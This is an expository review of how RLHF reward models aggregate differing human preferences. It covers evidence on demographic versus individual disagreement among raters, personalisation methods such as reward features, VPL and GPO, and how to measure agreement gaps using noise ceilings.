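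A gap can also appear when no group is a majority. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 liked concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. Their shared model agreed with the best-served group 56.2 percent of the time and with the other two about 41 percent. They call the best-served group the majority, but all three were the same size. The test set contained only about 15 raters, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that when several groups have different preferences, something other than group size can determine which one the model agrees with most.

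### The case for learning individual preferences

Gârbacea argues in a June 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, that developers should stop aggregating preferences. She writes that training on averaged preferences serves a hypothetical "average user" who may not match any real person well. If 60 percent of labelers like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, the assistant will learn to be direct. The problem also builds up, because the same person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style.

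Arithmetic supports her point. If users split 60/40 on each of those three traits, and the splits are independent, only 22 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three. The other 78 percent would want something different from what the shared model favors on at least one trait. So the people whom aggregation fails need not be a small or easily identified group.

Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about combining individual rankings into a collective one. Arrow showed that no method can meet four reasonable-sounding conditions at once. The collective ranking must be consistent, so that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. No single person may dictate it. If everyone prefers X to Y, X must rank higher. The order of X and Y must not depend on what people think of a third option. Gârbacea cautions that these conditions "do not transfer directly"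 to RLHF, because Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilities. She draws only the broader lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral.

The Borda result describes reward models more directly than the theorem, which does not imply that minorities lose. In the example with X, Y and Z, 60 percent of users prefer X to Y, yet Y gets the higher score. Without Z in the data, X scores higher than Y, even though no user's preference between them has changed. The developer who decides which answers people compare can therefore affect which group's preferred answer scores higher.

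An aggregated reward model can distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, contrary to Gârbacea's claim. It would assign a high probability to an answer that everyone prefers and about 50 percent to one that divides people evenly. The difficulty is knowing why people are split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that anonymous choices between two answers, however many are collected, cannot show whether a split comes from lasting disagreement or from people answering inconsistently. Some people may also have had no preference and picked an answer only because they had to.

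Asking the same person twice helps separate inconsistency from lasting disagreement between people. In the 80/20 example, two randomly chosen people give different answers 38 percent of the time, while one person asked twice changes their answer 18 percent of the time. If everybody picked the first answer with a probability of 74 percent, both rates would be 38 percent. Saravanan and colleagues showed that the difference between the two rates measures the lasting disagreement. A developer could therefore check for such disagreement by repeating a small part of the data collection.

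Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and none lose. This holds in the 80/20 example, where B's agreement rate would rise from 10 to 90 percent and A's would stay the same, but only because the example assumes that each user's group is already known. In practice, developers have to learn what each user wants. She answers the objection about cost by citing methods that store a small set of adjustments for each user and share the rest of the model. She also accepts that a system with detailed knowledge of a user's preferences could manipulate that user or shield them from opposing views. She therefore proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level would adapt freely, value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety rules would be the same for everyone.

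She also considers the objection that current assistants are good enough, since hundreds of millions of people use them. She replies that satisfied users have never tried a version that suits them better, and that the average can be high even when some people are badly served. Both points are fair, but they show only that a large hidden loss is possible. The size of the loss depends mainly on d, the share of pairs on which people want opposite things.

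### How often real groups disagree

The proofs and simulations do not help to estimate d, because the disagreement in them was assumed or built in. People who want only answers a child could follow and people who want only answers a specialist could follow are about as far apart as users can be. The experiments show what aggregation does to such groups, but not how common those groups are.

Some evidence from real people comes from LMArena, a website where visitors submit a request, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, sorted about 37,000 votes by whether the request was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two randomly drawn language groups would favour different models. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups would disagree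 42 to 47 percent of the time.

These pairs may overstate the disagreement, because they are the most extreme of 253 possible pairs and some of the groups had cast very few votes. The most disputed pair had 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and five in Chinese. With so few votes, groups with the same tastes would often end up on opposite sides by chance. A preference for one AI model over another also averages over many requests, so it is weak evidence of how often people disagree on a single pair of answers.

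*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranked AI models separately for different groups of participants. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. These shifts cannot be converted into a value of d either, because closely matched models can swap places when only a few people choose differently.

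*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, provides the clearest evidence of strong disagreement. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. Many people favoured a balance, but substantial numbers leaned clearly in each direction.

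Participants could disagree this much only because the answers differed. Zhang and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the same requests, and found that the models nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets contained at least one that reflected traditional values, compared with 60 percent when they asked the model for four answers with diverse values.

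So d depends on both the people and the answers they compare. If every answer to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, religious and secular users may well choose alike, in which case a shared model will predict both groups accurately. The religious users still don't get the answer they wanted, but this won't show up in the agreement gap. Researchers who select contrasting answers will see the conflict, but they will also find a larger d than they would in an ordinary dataset.

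## The view that demographic groups explain little of what people prefer

The aggregation argument applies to any people who share a preference, whether or not they share an age, gender or race. Some researchers doubt that demographic groups have preferences distinctive enough for the argument to apply to them. They hold that people within a group differ from one another far more than the groups' averages do. If so, a shared model should fail some people in every group at roughly the same rate, and knowing someone's group won't help much to predict whether the model serves that person badly.

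People who hold this view warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a person's view from their group's average. W. S. Robinson described the problem in 1950, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) applies it to people who label text. White raters may on average be more likely to call African American Vernacular English toxic, but this need not be true of every white rater. Suppose 40 percent of white raters and 30 percent of other raters call a comment toxic. Despite this difference, anyone who assumes that a given white rater finds the comment toxic will be wrong 60 percent of the time.

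### How much demographics explain

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people rated short texts, for example by scoring how offensive a Reddit comment is from 1 to 5. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variance (spread) in such ratings the raters' traits explain. If traits explained 100 percent, they would predict every rating exactly. Across ten datasets they explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. A similar calculation for how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election gave 72 percent, so the method can produce high figures. The traits in the election data and in the dataset with the 10.6 percent figure included attitudes and habits, so demographics alone presumably explain less.

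In offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, a US dataset, differences between the comments explain 29 percent of the variance and demographics explain 3 percent. The remaining 68 percent includes both lasting differences between individuals and inconsistent answers, which Hu and Collier's calculation does not separate.

Research on AI assistants provides some similar evidence. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used ratings of assistant answers by 1,394 participants in PRISM, the dataset that links ratings to personal profiles, to fit a line for each participant that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating. Of six traits (age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English), only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with these lines. It explained 1.8 percent of the variation in people's baseline ratings.

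People may still fall into groups that demographic categories miss. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes raters with short written summaries of their values and reports that these summaries contain more usable information about ratings than demographics do. Grouping raters by their summaries also explained more about their ratings than grouping them by the most predictive demographic traits.

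### Predicting individual raters

A more direct test is whether demographic information improves predictions of individual ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used a dataset in which 5,002 US raters made 111,780 judgments about whether comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan were toxic. Their baseline was a language model shared by all raters, with a separate final layer for each rater trained on that person's ratings. Another version added a layer for each demographic group. A control version kept these group layers but shuffled the raters among the groups at random, to check whether any gain came from the demographics or just from the larger model.

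The table shows F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 and here weight toxic and non-toxic comments equally. A model that labeled every comment toxic would score about 41.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
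| Aged 65 or older | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

Real groups gave no statistically significant gain over either alternative. People in different groups mostly rated different comments, so the six-point difference between men and women is not good evidence of a gap.

The baseline had already learned each person's habits, so demographics might still have been useful for predicting people it had not seen. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama 3 8B, in the form developers use for reward models, on five tasks with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The raters had judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number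 for the rater, or both.

When the test used new texts but raters the model had seen in training, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. A rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. When the raters were also new, demographics gave almost no gain over the text alone. An ID number can't help with a new rater, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate.

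Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues then found that the gain for familiar raters was largest for those whose combination of traits was unique, with no consistent gain for those with common combinations. In the tweet intimacy data, for example, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man in his late forties with no education beyond high school. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individual raters.

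*Beyond Demographics* also mentions the possibility that people with rare profiles have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. The test with new raters can't rule this out, because a model can't learn how people with a certain profile rate if none of them are in its training data. The negative result is therefore better supported for common groups than for the small ones that may need help most.

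Telling a language model a rater's demographic traits, without training it on ratings, gives mixed results. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, prompted five open models to predict how a person with certain traits would rate a text. Naming one to three traits helped four of the models predict toxicity ratings. For politeness, four of the five did best with no traits. Naming the rater's race lowered one model's agreement score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.35 to 0.25. The models usually did worse with all eight traits than with a few, but this comparison favors the smaller sets. The paper reports the best combination of each size, and there are 56 ways to choose three of the eight traits but only one way to choose all eight.

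### Studies in which demographics helped

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found demographics more useful, working with the same collection of toxicity ratings that Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues had sampled. Their model predicted each rating on a scale from 0 to 4. With the text alone, it was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding the rater's demographics reduced the error to 0.79. Adding survey answers instead, about the rater's online habits and experiences and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem, also reduced it to 0.79. With both, the error fell to 0.69, which is 22 percent lower than with the text alone.

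Demographics alone therefore improve predictions by about 10 percent when the model receives the full set of traits. Models that received a single trait did no better than the text-only model. The model given only race had an error of 0.88, and those given only gender, age or education had errors of about 1.

The name-tag effect may also explain part of the improvement. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9 percent of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person. They split the data by comment, and each person rated about 20 comments, so most raters in the test set probably also appeared in training. Using actual ID numbers made predictions worse, with an error of 0.92, which counts against this explanation. But Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model makes poor use of bare numbers, and adding IDs to demographics cut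 the error of an earlier system with a different design from 0.81 to 0.61 on the same ratings. Testing the model on raters who were not in the training data could settle the question.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) provided different evidence for group effects with their POPQUORN dataset. They recruited raters to match the US population by sex, age and race, and 262 of them scored the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher, white raters 0.10 points lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. People in their early sixties scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. All these differences were statistically significant, but the difference between men and women was not.

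Maurer, Linde and Lapesa showed in *Who and What?* (May 2026) that this significance depended on treating 13,036 ratings as independent evidence, though they came from only 262 people who rated about 50 comments each. One severe rater could therefore add about 50 high scores. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) raises the same concern, that a few raters' personal severity can look like a demographic bias.

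When Maurer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each rater, none of the previously significant demographic effects remained significant. The estimates hardly changed. The difference between Black and Asian raters went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.50. The group effects may therefore be real, but a sample of 262 people is too small to show it.

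Maurer and colleagues also analysed POPQUORN and three other datasets of harmful language with a larger model that included hundreds of features of the texts. No demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself in POPQUORN or in a dataset of hate-speech ratings. Attitudes predicted ratings better. In an international dataset, people who placed great moral importance on protecting the vulnerable rated comments differently from others. In the toxicity ratings that Fleisig and colleagues had used, so did people who thought a particular comment should be removed, but this result is nearly circular because thinking a comment should be removed is almost the same as finding it toxic.

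Demographics mattered mainly in combination with other things. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In the hate-speech data, older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among conservatives, but higher scores among liberals. The method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may miss some real ones. When the researchers split the international dataset's raters into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. On current evidence, belonging to a demographic group has little consistent effect on ratings overall, but it can affect how someone reacts to particular texts.

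### Why a significant difference can predict so little

A statistically significant difference between groups may be nearly useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 10,000 older and 10,000 younger people choose between a short answer and a long one, and 55 percent of the older people and 45 percent of the younger people choose the short one. The typical sampling error of this ten-point difference is only 0.7 points, so the result is highly significant. But someone who guesses each person's choice from their age will be right 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip, and age explains 1 percent of the variance in choices. A larger study would make the same difference more significant, but it would not reduce the overlap between the two groups.

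However, the agreement gap can be sizable even when explained variance is low. Suppose 70 percent of older people and 60 percent of younger people prefer the short answer. That answer is now the best prediction for everyone, so knowing a person's age does not help, and age explains only about 1 percent of the variance. Yet the model is right for 70 percent of the older group and 60 percent of the younger, a gap of ten points. Over many pairs, such gaps would cancel out if each group were sometimes the more divided one, but not if younger people were more divided on most pairs.

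### From offensive comments to assistant answers

Differences in ratings can overstate how much individuals' preferences differ, because some people simply give higher marks than others. *PEARL* (2026) reports that PRISM participants' average ratings of the same AI model had a standard deviation above 13 points, even for the model on which they agreed most. Raj found that correcting for each person's use of the rating scale reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The share of comparisons predicted correctly stayed at 68.3 percent, because raising or stretching all of someone's ratings does not change which answer they rated higher.

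The same applies to group differences. If Black raters score every comment 0.2 points higher than Asian raters do, the two groups will still agree on which of two comments is more offensive. Comparisons depend on whether people react differently to particular texts, which is the kind of effect Maurer and colleagues found the most support for. Their results may therefore be more relevant to preference models than the average differences in POPQUORN are.

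The estimates of how much demographics explain may not carry over well to assistant answers. Most of these raters lived in the United States, so the studies are weak evidence about differences between countries or languages. The topic probably matters too. Demographics and attitudes together predict how Americans vote far better than how they rate a comment, so they may predict choices between answers about politics better than choices between recipes.

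An experiment with real assistant users only partly supports the view. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare assistants without knowing which was which. An assistant that received a participant's demographics did about as well as one that also received a summary of their past preferences and conversations. An assistant trained to adapt to each individual was only slightly more popular than one trained on everyone's pooled preferences. The gain was small either because people agree more about assistant answers than the rating studies suggest, or because the training method failed to pick up their differences.

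### People with rare preferences

A trait can have little influence on average even when a model predicts the preferences of people with that trait very badly. Suppose 2 percent of users belong to a group that chooses answer A only 10 percent of the time, while everyone else chooses it 70 percent of the time. Because the group is small, membership explains only 3.3 percent of the variance in choices, about the same as the median in Hu and Collier's datasets. A shared model predicts A for everyone, so it is right about 70 percent of the majority's choices and 10 percent of the small group's.

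If the group differs from other users on only one request in ten, the explained variance falls to about 0.3 percent, but those requests may matter most to its members. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did, and they expect demographic information to be more useful for texts about the groups in question. Fleisig and colleagues predicted how members of the group targeted by a comment would rate it. These groups often had few raters in the data. Using demographics and survey answers reduced the prediction error from 0.89 to 0.73.

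People with rare preferences may also have no demographic trait in common. If so, an audit of a reward model by demographic group could find equal agreement rates across groups and still miss all of these people. The alternative is to sort users by support rate (how widely other users share their preferences) instead of by demographics.

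## The view that a model can learn each user's preferences from a few examples

Some researchers think personalisation solves both the shortage of data and the conflict between users, because a model can learn from everyone's comparisons what preferences tend to be about, such as length or tone. It then needs only a few comparisons from a new user to learn what that user prefers on each. On this view, someone with unusual tastes could get good predictions after answering about a dozen questions, even if the data includes few members of their demographic group.

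The idea comes from recommender systems. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes how these systems handle users who have each compared only a few items. Suppose a table of scores has a row for each of 1,000 users and a column for each of 10,000 answers. Filling it in directly would take 10 million scores. But if every row is a blend of the same six patterns, 66,000 numbers are enough. The patterns take 60,000, and each user, including any new one, takes six.

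Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that training a separate reward model for each person would typically take thousands of comparisons from that person. Few people would supply that many. *PerSPL* (2026) points out that each comparison requires the user to read and weigh two answers, so even regular users have short histories.

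### Users as weights on shared features

Bose and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, arrived at nearly the same method at about the same time. Instead of a single score, their reward models give each answer several numbers, called reward features, and combine them differently for each user:

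user's score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The features describe the answer and are the same for everyone. The weights describe how much a particular user cares about each feature.

The developer first collects comparisons, each labelled with a code for the person who made it. The developer then trains a network with the Bradley-Terry formula, fitting the features and every rater's weights together, without specifying what the features should be. The features are then frozen. A new user makes perhaps 10 to 30 comparisons, and the system fits only that user's weights, using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that works reliably with little data when there are few weights to fit.

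Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the features their model had learned from simulated users. Its descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Suppose a model has just two features, brevity and formality, and a new user, Ana, has a weight of 3 on brevity and 2 on formality. The model does not know this, so it shows her four pairs of answers:

| Pair | Answer A | Answer B | Ana picks | What the model learns |
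|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point briefer | Equally formal | A | She likes brevity |
| 2 | 1 point more formal | Equally brief | A | She likes formality |
| 3 | 1 point briefer | 1 point more formal | A | Brevity matters more to her |
| 4 | 1 point briefer | 2 points more formal | B | Brevity matters less than twice as much |

Ana's four choices don't determine her exact weights, but predicting which answer she will prefer rarely requires them. If one answer is three points briefer and the other is one point more formal, all the weights that fit her choices give the briefer one a higher score. The prediction is uncertain only when one answer's lead in formality is between one and two times the other's lead in brevity. If differences between answers are equally likely to point in any direction, her four choices are enough to predict her preference in about 90 percent of future pairs.

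This works so quickly because the model can already recognise brevity and formality, Ana always answers according to her weights, and the pairs are well chosen. If she misclicked one time in ten, at least one of her four answers would be wrong 34 percent of the time. Real systems therefore treat each choice as uncertain evidence and ask more questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a range of plausible weights from a user's comparisons before choosing which to use. Selecting the pairs carefully can reduce the number of questions needed. When Shenfeld and colleagues picked each pair to reduce the model's uncertainty about the user, 15 comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

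They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared pairs of answers to 30 requests. The system used the first 15 choices to fit a volunteer's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it tailored to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. Because the features came entirely from simulated users, this result indicates that they carried over to real people at least partly.

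But the experiment did not compare each volunteer's tailored answers with answers tailored to somebody else, so some of the advantage could come from changes that most people would like. In *PRISM-X*, the individually adapted assistant had a much smaller advantage, but it was compared with an assistant trained on everyone's pooled preferences, a stronger baseline than unmodified GPT-4o.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on many more users, all simulated. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, so 8,192 different users were possible. The model had to learn useful features itself. After 10 comparisons from each of 500 users who were not in the training data, it predicted about 70 percent of their choices correctly. Ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 users, so the model could not have identified each user exactly,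 but partial information about a user's preferences was still useful for prediction.

In the same test, Barreto and colleagues tried fitting personal weights to the features inside an ordinary reward model, trained without data on who made each comparison. This did no better than making no adjustment, so the features apparently need to come from training that keeps people's choices separate. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at chance when given the same 10 examples in their prompts, though current models may do better.

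The simulated users' properties were somewhat artificial, so Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models, trained on real people's comparisons, as stand-ins for users. They left out one reward model at a time, trained on the others, and adapted to the missing one with 50 examples. The method matched or beat a shared model in most cases. However, they had removed pairs on which the stand-ins largely agreed, so the test measures how well the method handles disagreement, not how much it would improve predictions overall.

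### Three other ways to represent a user

P-RLHF, a method from Li and colleagues, learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each user and places it before the user's request, like a few extra words describing the person. All users share one language model, which is trained together with the vectors. In one version, each user's vector is a common vector plus a personal offset. In another, it is a weighted blend of 10 or 100 shared vectors, which resembles the reward-feature method. Part of the training uses each user's own vector and part uses the common one, so that the common vector works reasonably well for anyone.

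A new user who supplies nothing gets the common vector, which makes the assistant behave much like one trained in the usual way. Users can also supply a written description of themselves. But as Dong and colleagues point out, the method has no built-in way to learn a new person's vector from a few comparisons, so doing that would take further training.

The largest gains came from six simulated users with opposing preferences, such as for concise or detailed answers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the personalised assistant's answers won about 90 percent of the time against those of two assistants without personalisation, and 70 percent of the time against those of an assistant whose prompt stated the user's preference. In the experiment on summary length, the assistant learned to give empty summaries to the simulated users who preferred shorter ones. This follows from their choices, but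 few real readers would want it.

Li and colleagues also trained the assistant on data from PRISM's real participants. GPT-4o played 20 of them, half of whom were new to the assistant, and judged answers to 76 requests. The personalised versions won 62 to 66 percent of the time against an assistant that had the participants' written profiles but no learned vectors. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so this advantage is smaller than it looks. The new participants had only the common vector and their profiles, so the result is not evidence of learning from a few examples.

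*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which can adapt to a new user without further training. An encoder turns several of the user's comparisons into a short code and estimates how uncertain that code is. The reward model takes the code as input when it scores a response for that user. All users share the encoder and the reward model, and the system computes a new user's code from about two to eight answers to survey questions.

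Poddar and colleagues simulated users with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which every answer has separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In a test with two users, one always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. VPL predicted 74.8 percent of their choices, compared with 49.8 percent for a shared model. With four users, each following a different quality, VPL predicted 61.5 percent and the shared model 53.5 percent.

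The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so the shared model had little chance of doing well with two users. The encoder also had an easy task, because the test contained the same two or four types of user as the training data, and it only had to identify which type each user belonged to. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of a user's survey answers were wrong. When half were wrong, which makes the answers useless, it did about as well as the shared model.

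*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a model to learn a group's preferences from examples. It adds a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to an existing language model. Each training step picks one group and randomly splits its known preferences into two parts, and the transformer is trained to predict the second part from the first. After training on many groups, it can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples, with no further training. All groups share the same transformer, so those examples are its only information about the new group.

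Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on survey answers from real people, scoring each method by how closely its predicted distribution of answers matched the actual one. Given 15 or 20 examples from a new group, GPO scored 7.1 percent higher than the next-best method for 22 US demographic groups and 8.4 percent higher for 14 countries. Each example gives the share of a group that chose each answer to a question, so it contains far more information than one person's choice between two answers.

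Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals, which is closer to what preference models have to do. They took 100 people from each of 15 surveys and 30 questions per person, then trained GPO on 40 percent of the people and tested it on the rest. Given 12 of a person's answers, GPO predicted the other 18 better than the rival methods did on all 15 topics. This is good evidence that a few answers can reveal something about a real person's opinions. But the questions were multiple-choice and each survey covered one topic, so the test does not show that 12 choices on one topic, such as recipes, would help predict choices on another, such as grief.

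Dong and colleagues later tested GPO on comparisons between written answers. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new simulated user, GPO came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on all of that user's data. Most of the evidence on assistant answers still comes from simulations. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) evaluates new methods on three widely used sets of simulated users, two of which Poddar and colleagues created.

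### More people or more comparisons from each

Developers can spend a fixed budget on many raters who each make a few comparisons or on a few raters who each make many. Barreto and colleagues analysed this choice mathematically. They derived a limit on how far a model's average loss on its training data can differ from its average loss across the whole population of users. If m raters make n comparisons each, and m is large, this limit is proportional to

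√((W/n + B) / m)

W measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and B measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Asking each rater for more comparisons shrinks only the term containing W. With a fixed set of raters, some error remains however much data they supply, because the developer does not know how other people would choose.

Suppose W is 0.09 and B is 0.01. The formula then gives the following values:

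| Raters | Comparisons from each | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.032 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 10,000 comparisons, but the error is a tenth as large with 10,000 raters as with 10. In general, the limit is lowest when every rater makes one comparison. Barreto and colleagues' simulations agreed with the theory in that accuracy for new users improved as the number of raters grew.

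A developer who wants to learn reward features could not follow this advice literally. To find the features, the model needs data on which preferences go together in the same person, and one comparison per person can't provide that. The theory is better read as an argument for collecting several comparisons from each of many people instead of relying on a few prolific labelers.

The result also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the eventual users. Recruiting ten times as many English speakers would not reveal how people who speak no English choose. The limit also applies to the average loss over all users, so a model could satisfy it and still predict a small group's choices badly.

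### Preferences that the features leave out

Suppose another new user, Ben, always prefers the more religious answer. He sees the same four pairs as Ana, and the more religious answers happen to be A, A, A and B. He therefore makes the same choices as she did, and the model assigns him the same preference for brief and fairly formal answers. If religious content is unrelated to brevity and formality, the model will predict his future choices correctly only half the time.

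More comparisons would correct the model's mistake without improving its predictions. After 1,000 comparisons, both weights would be close to zero, because neither brevity nor formality affects Ben's choices. The model would then give each answer about a 50 percent chance of being chosen. No other weights would do better, because two answers that differ only in religious content have the same features and so get the same score.

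Whether the model has a feature for religious content depends on the people in its training data. If 1 percent of them share Ben's concern, and adding the feature would raise the agreement rate for them from 50 to 90 percent, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features on PRISM's requests, for which they had generated additional simulated choices. A developer who relied on average accuracy could reasonably stop at six and leave out a feature that matters a great deal to a few users.

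Personalisation reduces the data each new user must supply, but someone must already have supplied enough data about what that user cares about. The view assumes that a new user resembles some mixture of the people already in the data. Shenfeld and colleagues express this assumption mathematically, saying that preferences "lie in a low-dimensional space". Poddar and colleagues likewise describe their test with wrong survey answers as a guide to how VPL would handle new users whose preferences resemble those in training.

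Some methods make a stricter assumption than others. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1, so every user is a mixture of the learned patterns. If one pattern favours brief, formal answers and the other favours brief, informal ones, no mixture of them can represent a person who likes long answers. Barreto and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues allow negative weights, so their models could represent this person as someone who dislikes brevity. This is the basis for Barreto and colleagues' claim that their method adapts even to people whose preferences the training data do not reflect. The method can handle a new combination of familiar concerns, but not a concern that none of its features capture.

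Some researchers who favour personalisation accept that ordinary training can neglect unusual users. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to find starting weights that adapt quickly to each new user. To keep training from favouring the majority, their method emphasises the users whose choices the model predicts worst. This could help the model learn a feature that matters to only a few people, provided some of them are in the training data.

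## Whether a gap can be measured when there is no correct answer

A predicted preference, unlike a speech transcript, can't be checked against a correct answer. The only evidence that someone prefers answer A is that they picked it, and they might pick B next week. If a model's predictions often disagree with a group's choices, the model may be mispredicting what the group wants, or the group's members may just answer less consistently than other people.

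When there is no correct answer, researchers can still measure whether a preference model agrees with one group's choices more often than another's. But they need to know how consistently each group answers, and they need many comparisons from small groups, which supply the fewest.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose a person has a true preference between two answers and states it with probability c. Even a model that knew every true preference would match only a share c of the recorded choices. This limit is the noise ceiling. Nobody can observe c directly, but asking people the same question twice gives an estimate. People repeat an answer if they state their true preference both times or misstate it both times, so

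repeat rate = c² + (1 − c)²

c = (1 + √(2 × repeat rate − 1)) / 2

If older users repeat their answers 82 percent of the time and younger users 68 percent, a model can agree with at most 90 percent of older users' answers and 80 percent of younger users' answers. A model that was right about everyone's preferences would therefore still show a ten-point gap in agreement.

Equal agreement rates can also hide a difference in accuracy. If a model agrees with both groups 75 percent of the time, it correctly predicts about 81 percent of the older users' true preferences and 92 percent of the younger users'. The agreement rates are equal only because the older users answer more consistently.

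*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, makes a similar correction for judgments with three possible answers. Its annotators agreed 71.7 percent of the time, which implies a ceiling of 83.9 percent on a model's agreement with them. The correction raises its model's agreement from 60.3 to 68.9 percent. But this method starts from agreement between different people, so it treats every difference of opinion as an error. If two people with opposite tastes each answer consistently, a personalised model could predict both perfectly. For preferences, the ceiling has to come from how often the same person gives the same answer when asked twice.

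The formula also assumes that people are equally consistent on every pair. Suppose they always repeat their answer on half the pairs and flip a coin on the other half. Their repeat rate is 75 percent, so the formula gives a ceiling of 85 percent, but the real ceiling is 75 percent. People who remember their first answer may also repeat it to seem consistent, which raises the repeat rate. A genuine change of mind lowers the rate and looks like noise.

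### What happens when researchers ask twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 82 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs came up repeatedly over as many as ten sessions, in a shuffled layout. People gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because people had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of trials.

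The ceiling therefore depends on which pairs people see. Suppose everyone is 99 percent consistent on easy pairs and 87 percent consistent on controversial ones. If a fifth of one group's pairs are controversial and four-fifths of another's are, their ceilings are about 97 and 89 percent. In datasets such as PRISM, where participants wrote their own requests, a group that asks about more divisive topics could have a lower agreement rate even if its members are as consistent as anyone else on similar pairs.

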